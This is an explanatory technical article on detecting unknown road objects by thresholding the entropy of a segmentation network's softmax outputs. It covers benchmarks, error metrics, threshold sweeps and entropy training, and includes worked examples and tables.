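# Thresholding entropy heatmaps to detect unknown road objects, and the limits of the method

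## How a network's uncertainty becomes a mask of unknown objects

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or sky, to every pixel of an image. In research on automated driving, a neural network labels each camera frame this way to show where the vehicle can drive and what is in its way. The network can only use the classes it learned in training, but streets also contain lost cargo, loose tyres and stray animals. Researchers call an object that fits none of the trained classes out-of-distribution (OOD).

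Entropy thresholding is one of the earliest and least computationally demanding ways to detect unknown objects. It uses the class probabilities that the network already computes. For each pixel, it calculates their entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, and marks the pixel if the entropy exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the method's only setting, and most of the difficulty is in choosing it, because a low threshold causes many false alarms on the road and a high one misses real obstacles.

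### A closed list of classes

Most networks in this field learn their classes from Cityscapes, a collection of street images. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes recording them from a moving car in 50 cities, mostly in Germany. Annotators outlined the contents of 5,000 images in fine detail, which took more than an hour and a half per image. The recordings show daytime streets in good or medium weather, according to Cityscapes' *Dataset overview*.

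The team defined 30 classes but excluded the rarest from the benchmark, which uses 19. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmseg.datasets.cityscapes*, part of an open-source library, lists them. Eight cover people and vehicles: person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck and train. The other eleven cover the surroundings: road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation, sky, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic sign and traffic light. Annotators chose the label "void" where the right class was unclear, and training skips those pixels.

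A wooden crate that has fallen off a lorry fits none of the network's 19 classes, and neither does a sheep or a sofa. The network still computes a score for every class at each of the crate's pixels, and the standard rule assigns each pixel the class with the highest score. The crate may be labelled as wall, as car or as a patchwork of several classes. If it is labelled as road, a planner that relies on the resulting map may not brake for it. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tiger that a state-of-the-art segmentation network labels "person" with high confidence.

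In a closed set, every pixel must receive one of the listed classes, even if none fits. Adding classes would help only so far. In *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020) point out that an open street can hold countless kinds of object, that new classes need large amounts of annotated data, and that extra classes may even make a network less accurate. A single catch-all class would still need training examples of everything else, or at least a good substitute for it.

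*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) defines OOD objects by class rather than appearance, so a car in a novel colour is still a car. The paper also acknowledges that some class borders are fuzzy, since it is hard to say whether a rickshaw is an unusual car or an object outside the listed classes.

### From scores to an entropy heatmap

The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class at each pixel. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The probabilities always sum to 1, even at a pixel that resembles none of the classes, so after softmax such a pixel can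 differ from a pixel of plain asphalt only in how the probability is spread across the classes.

Entropy measures the spread. For a pixel with class probabilities f₁, f₂ and so on up to the last of q classes, it is

E = −Σ fⱼ log fⱼ

where the sum runs over all q classes. E is close to 0 when one class holds nearly all the probability. It reaches its maximum, log q, when every class holds the same share, 1/q. Dividing by the maximum gives the normalised entropy, E / log q, which runs from 0 to 1 whatever the number of classes and does not depend on the base of the logarithm.

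Chan and colleagues use this definition in the main text of their 2020 paper. An equation in their appendix divides by q instead of log q. This looks like a misprint, because with 19 classes the value could not exceed 0.155, which is below most of the paper's thresholds.

If a network gives two of the 19 Cityscapes classes a probability of 0.5 each at a pixel, the entropy is log 2, or 0.69 in natural logarithms. Dividing by the maximum, log 19 or 2.94, gives a normalised entropy of 0.24. The table lists this case and five others. Its last column gives the number of equally likely classes that would produce the same entropy.

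| Probabilities at the pixel | Highest probability | Normalised entropy | Equally likely classes with the same entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 on each of two classes | 0.50 | 0.24 | 2 |
| One third on each of three classes | 0.33 | 0.37 | 3 |
| 0.5 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 0.50 | 0.73 | 8.5 |
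| 1/19 on every class | 0.05 | 1.00 | 19 |

Two of these pixels have a highest probability of 0.5, yet one has three times the entropy of the other. Maximum softmax, a simpler score that uses only the highest probability, is the same for both. Blum and colleagues test both scores because entropy captures more of the information in the softmax output.

Uncertainty between two classes produces fairly low entropy. At a kerb, where road meets sidewalk, a network may well assign each class about half the probability, which gives a normalised entropy of only 0.24. A pixel scores high only when the network spreads probability across many classes. The method is used in the hope that unknown objects cause this wider spread.

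Computing the entropy at every pixel gives an entropy heatmap, whose colours show how uncertain the network is at each point. A frame of 2048 by 1024 pixels has about 2.1 million entropy values, computed from roughly 40 million probabilities. The network has already produced these probabilities, so the heatmap needs no second model or second pass through the network.

### From the heatmap to separate objects

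The OOD mask contains every pixel whose normalised entropy is at least t, a chosen threshold between 0 and 1. A standard image-processing step then groups touching pixels in the mask into connected components. Each component is a predicted segment and counts as one detected object. Conventions differ on whether pixels that meet only at a corner are touching; *SegmentMeIfYouCan* treats all eight surrounding pixels as neighbours.

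Each threshold t corresponds to an even choice among some number of classes. An even choice among m classes has a normalised entropy of log m / log 19, which equals t when m = 19^t. At t = 0.3, the mask therefore contains every pixel at least as uncertain as an even choice among 2.4 classes. The number rises to 4.4 at t = 0.5 and 7.9 at t = 0.7. A threshold of 0.3 leaves out the two-way tie at the kerb but includes a three-way tie. The number also depends on the length of the class list. For a network with 100 classes, t = 0.5 would correspond to an even choice among 10.

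A pixel cannot enter the mask if its highest class probability is too large. For a given highest probability, entropy is greatest when the remainder is spread evenly over the other classes, so at t = 0.3 no pixel with more than 0.85 on a single class can qualify. The limit is about 0.70 at t = 0.5 and about 0.53 at t = 0.7. At these thresholds, the mask therefore misses confident mistakes. If the network gives "person" a probability of 0.95 at the pixels of the tiger, for example, their normalised entropy is at most 0.12. A threshold low enough to catch them would also mark every pixel along the kerb where two classes tie.

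*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) explains that high entropy can come from an unknown object or from an unclear view of a known one, and that it reliably indicates an unknown object only where unclear views are absent. Street images contain many unclear views. When two annotators independently labelled the same 30 Cityscapes images, Cordts and colleagues found that they agreed on 96% of pixels, or 98% after excluding those that either had marked void. Even 2% of a frame with 2.1 million pixels is about 42,000 pixels, though human disagreement is only a rough guide to where a network will be uncertain.

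Lowering t can only add pixels to the mask, so the mask at t = 0.3 always contains every pixel of the mask at t = 0.5. The number of predicted segments can rise or fall, because the new pixels may form segments of their own or join two existing segments into one.

### What a vehicle could do with the mask

Chan and colleagues see the mask as a trigger for a fallback policy that replaces normal operation when the system detects something outside its classes. The car might slow down, steer around the spot or hand control to a person. The right response depends on the object, but the mask gives only a location. Shoeb and colleagues note that an animal calls for a different response from lost cargo, and that there seems to be little research on how planning software should use such detections. They also mention a use away from the road, where engineers search recordings for unusual objects. A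 false alarm there takes a moment of a reviewer's attention, whereas in traffic both false alarms and missed objects can hurt people.

A vehicle can't react to an object it fails to detect. *Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) cites US figures of 25,000 crashes a year due to road debris, reported in 2004, and about 150 deaths in 2011 in accidents involving lost hazardous cargo. Those figures are old and describe ordinary traffic. A recent failure of a driverless fleet involved signs rather than debris. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles after more than a dozen incidents in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones.

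Unnecessary braking is also dangerous, especially for heavy vehicles with traffic behind them. *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, an article in the trucking publication Land Line, covers a recall of more than 6,000 trucks whose radar may mistake objects in the left lane for relevant vehicles and cause unintended braking. The article also describes a US investigation, opened in 2023, into false braking on two other makes of truck. When the investigation opened, the regulator had 24 reports involving a crash, 13 involving an alleged injury and one involving a death.

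Other cases look milder. The same regulator closed its inquiry into unexpected slowing by nearly 695,000 Tesla cars after finding a low demonstrated safety risk, as Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports. According to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026), drivers described losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed, and no car came to a complete stop. These cases don't measure how often an entropy mask would trigger braking, but they suggest that the harm from a false alarm depends heavily on how the car responds. The best threshold for a gentle slowdown may therefore differ from the best one for an emergency stop.

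### Counting the errors

Researchers count errors either by pixel or by object. At the pixel level, a true positive (TP) is a marked pixel that belongs to an OOD object. A false positive (FP) is a marked pixel of a known class, and a false negative (FN) is an OOD pixel that the mask leaves out. Precision is the share of marked pixels that are OOD, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of OOD pixels that the mask contains, TP / (TP + FN). The F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), is high only when precision and recall are both high.

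For example, a patch of 20 pixels might include four that belong to a crate on the road. The crate's pixels have normalised entropies of 0.80, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.25. Three road pixels have entropies of 0.65, 0.40 and 0.35, and the other 13 are below 0.2.

| Threshold t | Crate pixels marked (of 4) | Road pixels marked (of 16) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
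| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 3 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

No threshold separates the crate from the road here, because one road pixel has a higher entropy than three of the crate's four pixels. Two other measures describe the overlap without relying on any single row of the table.

AuPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold varies. A common way to compute it, called average precision, is to rank the pixels from highest to lowest entropy, record the precision at each crate pixel, and take the mean. The four precisions are 1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/7, so the result is about 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives roughly the share of OOD pixels, here 0.2.

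FPR95 is the share of known pixels that the mask wrongly includes once the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of OOD pixels, so a lower value is better. With only four crate pixels, reaching 95% means catching all of them, which requires t = 0.25. At that threshold, the mask also includes three of the 16 road pixels, so FPR95 is 0.19.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure because OOD pixels are rare. They make up 0.7% of the evaluated pixels in the LostAndFound test images, so an empty mask would be 99.3% accurate. Blum and colleagues therefore rank methods by average precision (AuPRC). They also report FPR95, because false alarms at high recall matter for safety. Even a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would wrongly flag about 2,100 pixels in a full frame. Neither measure supplies a threshold for a working vehicle, since AuPRC summarises all thresholds and the threshold for FPR95 is set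 using the test labels. Shoeb and colleagues stress that a deployed system needs a single threshold fixed in advance.

Counting by object comes closer to what a driver would care about. Chan and colleagues treat a predicted segment as correct if it shares at least one pixel with a real OOD object, and as a false alarm if it shares none. An object is missed if none of its pixels are marked. They chose this rule because it gives the smallest possible number of overlooked objects. In the example at t = 0.5, the crate counts as found although half its pixels are unmarked. If the one marked road pixel lies apart from the crate, it is a separate false alarm and counts as much as a false segment the size of a car. The rule also tolerates oversized segments, so one that spills across half the road is correct if it shares a pixel with the crate. Later benchmarks require more overlap.

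### LostAndFound and Fishyscapes

LostAndFound, from Pinggera and colleagues, is one of two test sets that recur throughout this work. It has 2,104 annotated frames from 112 video sequences in 13 street settings, with 37 types of obstacle, including a pallet and a football. Its labels cover only the road surface and the obstacles, so false alarms on a hedge or a house front are not counted. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* criticises it for treating children and bicycles as unknown objects, although Cityscapes includes both people and bicycles. The original paper reports 1,068 test frames, while Chan and colleagues use 1,203.

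Fishyscapes, from Blum and colleagues, includes a synthetic set called Static, made by pasting sheep, dogs, sofas and other objects into Cityscapes images. Thirty of these images are public and 1,000 form a hidden test set. Fishyscapes also includes 100 validation and 275 test frames from LostAndFound, with new labels that cover the background as well. Chan and colleagues base their Fishyscapes comparisons mainly on the 30 public images, a far smaller sample than their LostAndFound set.

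## 2016 to 2020: thresholding the entropy of an unmodified network

### The softmax baseline for whole images

Research on this problem began with whole images. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) asked whether an image classifier's probabilities could show that a picture fits none of its classes. Their detector uses only the highest softmax probability and labels the picture out-of-distribution (OOD) if that value is below a threshold. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits this work with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the baseline as still hard to beat.

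Its success was not obvious in advance, because softmax probabilities are a poor measure of confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, the highest probability averaged 91%. They attribute this to the exponential function in softmax, which turns small differences between raw scores into large differences between probabilities. Suppose that a network with 19 classes gives one class the highest raw score at a pixel, and the other 18 tie. If the lead is 3, the leading class has a probability of 0.53 and the normalised entropy is 0.70. Increasing the lead to 7 raises the probability to 0.98 and cuts the entropy to 0.04.

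The baseline works anyway because known images usually receive even higher probabilities than unknown ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured this with AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random known image and a random unknown image in the right order. Guessing gives 50%. A classifier trained on small photographs in ten classes reached 95% when the unknown images were pictures of indoor and outdoor scenes. Yet its highest probability on those scenes averaged 72%, so at least two-fifths of them must have scored above 50%, and a threshold of 50% would have accepted them. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that AUROC sidesteps the choice of threshold, so a high AUROC does not show where to set one.

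They also tried scoring images by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the softmax probabilities from a uniform distribution. This score equals log q − E, so it ranks images in exactly the reverse order of their entropy. Its results were highly correlated with those of the highest softmax probability.

The two scores differ more on street scenes. Chan and colleagues used one network for both and measured an AuPRC of 0.46 for entropy and 0.27 for maximum softmax on LostAndFound. On the 30 public Fishyscapes images, the values were 0.28 and 0.17. Entropy loses its advantage on LostAndFound at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD pixels, where it wrongly marks 35% of road pixels and maximum softmax marks 32%.

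### The move to single pixels

A segmentation network classifies every pixel, so the baseline carries over without new mathematics. A photo service can use the baseline to reject a whole picture, but a car can't discard a frame just because it contains one crate. In their survey, Zhao et al. (2025) call the extension to segmentation crucial for driving systems because they must locate the anomaly.

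*Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (Angus, Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) tested how well methods designed for whole images work on individual pixels. It adapted seven scores and tested them on two networks trained on Cityscapes, PSPNet and DeepLabv3+. Maximum softmax and entropy need only the network's existing output. ODIN, a variant of maximum softmax, first divides the raw class scores by a constant to make the probabilities more even. Another score measures how far a pixel's internal features lie from the average for each class (the Mahalanobis distance). Two scores measure how much the network's answers vary over several runs with random parts switched off (dropout). The last score comes from an extra output branch that learns to estimate confidence.

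The test images came mainly from two collections. SUN contains many kinds of scene, including conference rooms and forests, and has thousands of labels that Cityscapes lacks. The India Driving Dataset shows real traffic. The team treated its auto-rickshaws as unknown and its cars as known, and ignored everything else.

Every method did much worse on pixels than it had on whole images, where the original papers reported values of about 0.95 and above. The order of the methods also changed. A dropout score called mutual information was among the worst with PSPNet and the best with DeepLabv3+ on the Indian images. However, the abstract of *Towards Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, a master's thesis from the same year (Angus, 2019), claims that the ranking of methods does transfer to pixels. The abstract mentions one new dataset and the paper uses two, so the added tests may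 explain the difference. On SUN with PSPNet, three of the scores keep their original order.

These tests are a poor guide to how well entropy finds lost cargo, because an auto-rickshaw looks much more like a car than a pallet does, and conference rooms are not road scenes. In the paper's more encouraging opening example, the network labels two storage crates from LostAndFound almost entirely as road, but maximum softmax highlights both clearly.

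The study also gives a practical reason for not modifying the network. Adding dropout to DeepLabv3+ lowered its mean intersection over union (mIoU) on Cityscapes from 0.79 to 0.73. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where a prediction and the true region overlap, divided by the area they cover together, and mIoU averages it over the classes. Entropy and maximum softmax don't affect mIoU because they are computed only from the network's output.

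In one example, both networks mistook an auto-rickshaw for a car, and its entropy was about the same as that of the real cars nearby. In another, a flooded road was labelled "road" with low entropy. But entropy was high in places that held nothing unknown, including shaded areas, the far end of the street and the borders between classes. Angus and colleagues tried to remove the border lines with standard image filters, but scores improved by only about 0.001. They also found higher average entropy for known classes on Indian roads than in Cityscapes, so a threshold that suits German streets would mark more of an Indian street as unknown.

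*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) addresses object recognition instead. The input is a cropped picture of a single object, and the detector compares the network's output for it with the typical output for the predicted class. The method can reject a picture of a deer as none of the known road users, but a separate step must first find the deer and crop it from the scene.

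### An early detector for objects on the road

*Detecting Anything Overlooked in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, 2022) reprints a 2020 paper in which Dominik Brüggemann, Chan and three others built a complete detector around an entropy threshold. They ran a DeepLabv3+ network trained on Cityscapes on the LostAndFound test images and set the threshold t to 0.5. On paving stones, the network often gave road and sidewalk similar probabilities, so the threshold had to be above 0.24, the entropy of a two-way tie. Thin lines of high entropy also ran along almost every border between classes. To remove them, the team blurred the thresholded heatmap, kept the brighter areas, removed pixels from the edges of each area and then expanded the remaining areas again.

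The detector searched only the part of the image where a car might drive. It gave every pixel that remained after filtering a twentieth label, "unidentified street object". The team chose the settings by trial and judgement, and says the settings still need tuning.

With a search area adapted to each image, the detector produced 10,170 segments, of which 9,310 (92%) were false, meaning they touched no labelled obstacle. This figure overstates the problem, because a segment on an unlabelled dumpster at the roadside also counts as false. Brüggemann and colleagues use the count only to indicate how large the search area is. With a smaller, fixed area, the detector produced 5,210 segments, of which 4,428 were false, but this area completely excluded 145 of the 1,864 obstacles.

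Without using entropy, the network had already given at least one pixel a label other than road, sidewalk or terrain in 1,235 of the 1,864 obstacles. The entropy segments touched 541 obstacles, but including these raised the total only to 1,238. A planner would avoid a crate labelled "wall" whether or not its entropy was high, so on this measure the detector added three obstacles.

The measure favors the unaided network, since a single stray pixel counts as a find. If a find requires an IoU above 0.1, the entropy segments raise the total from 855 to 909. If it requires an IoU above 0.5, they raise the total from 431 to 526. The detector mostly covered more of the objects that the network had already partly distinguished from the ground. It also gave a single label to objects that the network had split into several classes, but these counts do not measure that improvement. Neither method marked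 any pixel on about a third of the obstacles.

### The sweep from 0.1 to 0.7

Chan and colleagues, in their paper of December 2020, measured what the threshold does on its own. Their baseline is a stronger DeepLabv3+ with an mIoU of 0.90 on Cityscapes and publicly available weights. They ran it on 1,203 LostAndFound test images, without retraining or filtering, and counted errors at seven thresholds. (The paper repeats the sweep after retraining and filtering, which belongs to the next stage of the research.)

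| Threshold t | False alarms | False alarms per image | Missed objects | Share of objects missed | Road pixels wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33,584 | 27.9 | 77 | 5% | 7.60% |
| 0.2 | 19,456 | 16.2 | 136 | 8% | 2.48% |
| 0.3 | 7,349 | 6.1 | 218 | 13% | 0.38% |
| 0.4 | 3,214 | 2.7 | 377 | 23% | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | 809 | 0.67 | 662 | 40% | 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 158 | 0.13 | 1,084 | 65% | under 0.01% |
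| 0.7 | 10 | 0.008 | 1,511 | 91% | under 0.01% |

The per-image and share-missed columns are calculated from the paper's counts. The share missed also requires the total number of objects, found plus missed. F1 depends only on the numbers of false alarms, missed objects and found objects, so the number found can be calculated from the F1 score and the other two counts. Six of the seven rows fit a total of about 1,660. Brüggemann and colleagues counted 1,864 objects in the same test set, which would lower the share missed at t = 0.5 from 40% to 36%.

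The exception is the row for t = 0.6, which seems to contain an error. The paper reports an F1 of 0.69, but its own counts give about 0.48. The retrained network's F1 at the same threshold is also 0.69, so someone may have copied the number into the wrong column. This matters because the paper calls t = 0.6 the best baseline. That threshold does give the fewest total errors (1,242), but the highest F1 is 0.58, at t = 0.5.

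Raising the threshold t removes far fewer false alarms per lost object at high values of t than at low ones. Going from 0.2 to 0.3 removes 12,107 false alarms and loses 82 objects, or about 148 false alarms per object. The ratio falls to about eight false alarms per object between 0.4 and 0.5, and to 1.5 between 0.5 and 0.6. The last step, from 0.6 to 0.7, removes 148 false alarms and loses 427 objects. Whether a step is worth taking depends on how serious a missed object is compared with a false alarm, which later work on setting thresholds addresses.

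No threshold in the table looks suitable for a vehicle. A camera recording ten frames a second would produce about 61 false segments a second at t = 0.3 and about seven at t = 0.5, although many would be the same patch seen again in the next frame. At t = 0.7 a false segment would appear about once every 12 seconds, but the car would miss nine objects out of ten.

Low thresholds also worsen the labelling of known classes, because every pixel marked as OOD loses its ordinary label. On Cityscapes the network's mIoU stays within one percentage point of 0.90 for thresholds of 0.3 and above, but drops by five points at t = 0.2. Chan and colleagues therefore regard 0.3 as the lowest acceptable threshold.

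The counts come from one network. A weaker one, DualGCN, reached an AuPRC of 0.36 with entropy on LostAndFound and only 0.07 on Fishyscapes, where the DeepLabv3+ baseline scored 0.28. On LostAndFound with the DeepLabv3+ network, other scores improved on entropy's AuPRC of 0.46 only modestly or not at all. ODIN matched it, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.48 and dropout reached 0.55. Dropout took 33 seconds per image and the Mahalanobis distance took 73, compared with 2.4 for entropy.

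### How the counting rules shape the numbers

Under the one-pixel matching rule, the column of missed objects does not show how much of each object the mask covers. At t = 0.3, the network marks slightly less than half of all OOD pixels, yet only 13% of objects count as missed.

Isolated road pixels add to the false alarms. Chan and colleagues considered requiring a minimum segment size but decided against it because they wanted to overlook as few objects as possible. A minimum size would have reduced the false alarms without changing the threshold, but it would probably also have caused the method to miss some small or distant obstacles.

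The table also leaves out marks outside the labelled road. A car would have to handle those too, or reliably identify which part of the image is road.

### Overlapping entropies

The entropy values of road pixels and OOD pixels overlap, so no threshold separates them completely. In the LostAndFound images, the median entropy is 0.02 for road pixels and 0.29 for OOD pixels, but the OOD values vary widely. A quarter of them are below 0.13 and another quarter are above 0.44. One in ten OOD pixels has an entropy below 0.04, as do three-quarters of road pixels.

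A threshold of 0.04 would therefore catch 90% of OOD pixels but wrongly mark a quarter of the road. Road pixels outnumber OOD pixels by about 140 to one in the evaluated area, so the mask would contain roughly 40 road pixels for every OOD pixel it caught. At t = 0.3, the mask contains nearly half of the OOD pixels and only 0.38% of road pixels, but because there is so much more road, about half of the marked pixels are still road.

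Most objects also contain a spot where the network is quite uncertain, surrounded by pixels where it is much less so. One pixel above the threshold is enough to detect an object, so an object is missed only when the threshold exceeds its highest entropy. The column of missed objects therefore implies that 40% of objects peak below 0.5 and 65% below 0.6. The median peak is between these values, about twice the median of individual OOD pixels.

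### Confident mistakes

At t = 0.1, the mask already covers 7.6% of the road, but 77 objects still have no marked pixel. Normalised entropy can be below 0.1 only if one class has a probability above 0.91, so the network labels every pixel of these objects with high confidence.

The auto-rickshaw and the flooded road in the study by Angus and colleagues show how this happens. The network finds enough of the features it associates with "car" or "road" to give that class a large lead over the others, and softmax does not register that other features are missing. However, an object that resembles a known class can still produce high entropy. In Chan's dissertation, the network labels a child's ride-on toy car "car", but with visibly raised entropy. Whether high entropy accompanies a wrong label seems to depend on the size of the lead, which a person looking at the scene would struggle to predict.

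### Borders, distance and shade

False alarms have a different cause. In many places, every object is familiar but the view is unclear, so the network's uncertainty is justified. Shoeb and colleagues distinguish such unclear views from unknown objects.

Class borders are the most regular case. A threshold of 0.3 should exclude a two-way tie between road and sidewalk, but at real borders the probability is seldom split between only two classes. If each of the two has a probability of 0.45 and the remaining 0.10 is spread over the other 17 classes, the entropy rises to 0.42. With 0.40 on each and 0.20 spread over the rest, it reaches 0.55, which exceeds the threshold of t = 0.5 that Brüggemann and colleagues used. A small amount of probability spread over many unlikely classes adds a lot of entropy, which helps to explain why their border lines survived thresholding and needed filters.

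Distance has a similar effect. Near the end of a street, one pixel may cover parts of the road, a kerb and a parked car, so no single label is correct for it. In a Cityscapes example from Angus and colleagues, values are high for most pixels at the end of the road and along the side of the street shaded by a building. They suggest that shadows, partly hidden objects and distant objects account for much of the gap between pixels and whole images. A shadow across one corner of a photograph can change everything visible at a particular pixel while hardly affecting what the whole image shows.

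Filters remove some of this, but they work by size and shape, and a small obstacle far ahead may occupy no more pixels than a fragment of a border line. Stripping two layers of pixels from every marked area deletes the obstacle along with the fragment.

### From a few wrong pixels to thousands of false segments

At t = 0.3 the network wrongly marks only 0.38% of road pixels, but the mask contains 7,349 false segments, about five for every object found. Some of the wrongly marked pixels don't contribute to this count because they belong to segments that also touch a real object.

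The discrepancy comes from the size of the images. If the labelled road fills a quarter of the frame, it has about 524,000 pixels, and 0.38% of them is about 2,000. Divided among six false segments, that is roughly 330 pixels each, or a patch of about 18 by 18. These patches cover a negligible share of the road, but a system that reacts to objects could treat each one as an obstacle.

Raising the threshold reduces the marked area much faster than the number of segments. Between t = 0.1 and t = 0.3, the wrongly marked share of the road falls by a factor of 20, but the number of false segments falls only by a factor of 4.6. Entropy in a patch of uncertain road usually peaks in the middle, so the patch shrinks towards that peak as the threshold rises and disappears only once the threshold passes it. A patch may also split as it shrinks. For example, a border line 300 pixels long that drops below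 the threshold every 30 pixels would become ten separate false segments.

This is why a method can score very well on pixel measures and still produce a useless list of detected objects. For the same reason, a small improvement in the pixel scores is a poor guide to how many times a car would brake.

### Errors that a better threshold could remove

Choosing the threshold well removes many errors. False alarms and missed objects together total 33,661 at t = 0.1, 7,567 at t = 0.3 and 1,242 at t = 0.6. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 would avoid more than 6,000 errors overall, but the system would miss 866 more objects.

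At t = 0.6, 158 false segments and 1,084 missed objects remain. Lowering the threshold finds more objects but also adds false alarms, so no single value tested eliminates both kinds of error. A finer search between 0.5 and 0.7 might give slightly fewer total errors, but some patches of ordinary road would still have a higher peak entropy than most of the objects.

A threshold that varied from frame to frame could do somewhat better. A threshold of t = 0.5 misses an object whose entropy peaks at 0.45, even if the road around it never exceeds 0.2. A lower threshold for that frame would detect the object without false alarms. The published counts pool all 1,203 images, so they do not show how common such frames are. In frames where the road's entropy peaks higher than the object's, no threshold can mark the object without also marking some of the road.

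The 77 objects that the network labels confidently at every pixel are the hardest to detect. A threshold below 0.1 might detect some of them, but the mask would then contain more than 28 false segments per image. Detecting them without too many false segments requires a network that responds differently to unfamiliar objects, or a score that uses more than the softmax probabilities. Retraining can make the network worse at labelling known classes, so *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still leaves the segmentation network unmodified and changes only how the detector scores each pixel.

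## 2020 to 2024: training for high entropy and filtering false alarms

Ordinary training raises a segmentation network's probability for the correct class at each labelled pixel. Every labelled pixel belongs to one of the 19 classes, so the network is never trained on unknown objects. In their 2020 paper, Chan and colleagues therefore retrained a network on street scenes mixed with photographs of unrelated objects, and trained it to produce high entropy on those objects, a method called entropy training. They then added a small second model, the meta classifier, which checks each predicted segment and discards likely false alarms.

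### A loss with two parts

Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss. In entropy training, the loss L combines an average over known pixels with an average over unfamiliar ones:

L = (1 − λ) × average of ℓ_in + λ × average of ℓ_out

For a known pixel whose correct class has probability f_y, the first loss is ℓ_in = −log f_y. This is the usual cross-entropy, which falls to 0 as the correct class approaches a probability of 1. An unfamiliar pixel has no correct class, so the second loss takes the same quantity for each of the q classes and averages the results:

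ℓ_out = −(1/q) Σ log fⱼ

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Chan and colleagues set it to 0.9, which gives the second average nine times the weight of the first.

The second loss, ℓ_out, is smallest when every class has the same probability. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function's values is never less than its value at the average input. A convex function is one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl. The function −log is convex, and ℓ_out is the average of −log fⱼ over the classes, so ℓ_out is at least −log of the average probability. The q probabilities sum to 1, so their average is 1/q, and −log(1/q) equals log q. With 19 classes, the smallest possible loss is about 2.94, reached only when every class has a probability of 1/19. Entropy reaches its maximum, also log q, at the same point.

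If one class has a probability of 0.99 and the others share the rest evenly, ℓ_out is 7.10. It falls to 4.93 when that class has a probability of 0.9, and to 3.43 at 0.5.

The paper proves that minimising ℓ_out and maximising entropy have the same optimum. It describes the two as equivalent, but away from that optimum they can differ. If 18 classes share the probability evenly and the nineteenth has almost none, the normalised entropy is 0.98, yet ℓ_out grows without limit as the nineteenth probability approaches zero.

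This difference probably helps correct confident mistakes. Suppose a network gives "road" a probability of 0.99 at a pixel of an unfamiliar object and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. The slope of the loss determines how strongly a training step lowers the raw score for road. The slope is 0.99 − 1/19, or about 0.94, for ℓ_out but only about 0.07 for the entropy itself, so training on entropy directly would correct such a pixel slowly.

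### A theoretical case for entropy

Entropy training is based on the assumption that entropy is the right signal to strengthen. In the book chapter *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2022) argue for this assumption from information theory, in which an observation of probability p carries information −log p. Because rarer observations carry more information, they treat an anomaly as an observation with exceptionally high information.

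For segmentation, an observation is an image together with the true class of each pixel. Its information is the sum of two parts, one for the classes given the image and one for the image itself. The true classes aren't available while driving, so the chapter replaces the first part with its expected value, which is the entropy. The second part requires estimating how probable the whole image is, and such estimates are unreliable for data with millions of values.

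The chapter argues that the entropy part can be large because it adds up over all pixels. For a full Cityscapes frame, the maximum is about 2.1 million pixels times 2.94 per pixel, or 6.2 million. But the actual entropy can be much lower, since it is close to 0 on most road pixels. Dropping the second part also requires assuming that street images are roughly equally probable, which the chapter says needs further critical evaluation. This assumption seems least safe under domain shift, for example when a network trained on dry German streets is used in snow.

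### Photographs of everyday objects

The unfamiliar objects came from COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Chan and colleagues removed every image that showed a person, a car or any other object from the Cityscapes classes, and every image less than 480 pixels wide or high. This left 46,751 images of animals, food, furniture and other things that rarely appear on a road.

They started from their baseline, a trained DeepLabv3+ network. In each epoch, or pass through the training data, they added 297 randomly chosen COCO images to all 2,975 Cityscapes training images and trained on crops of 480 by 480 pixels. They trained for four epochs, so they used at most 1,188 COCO images, less than 3% of those available.

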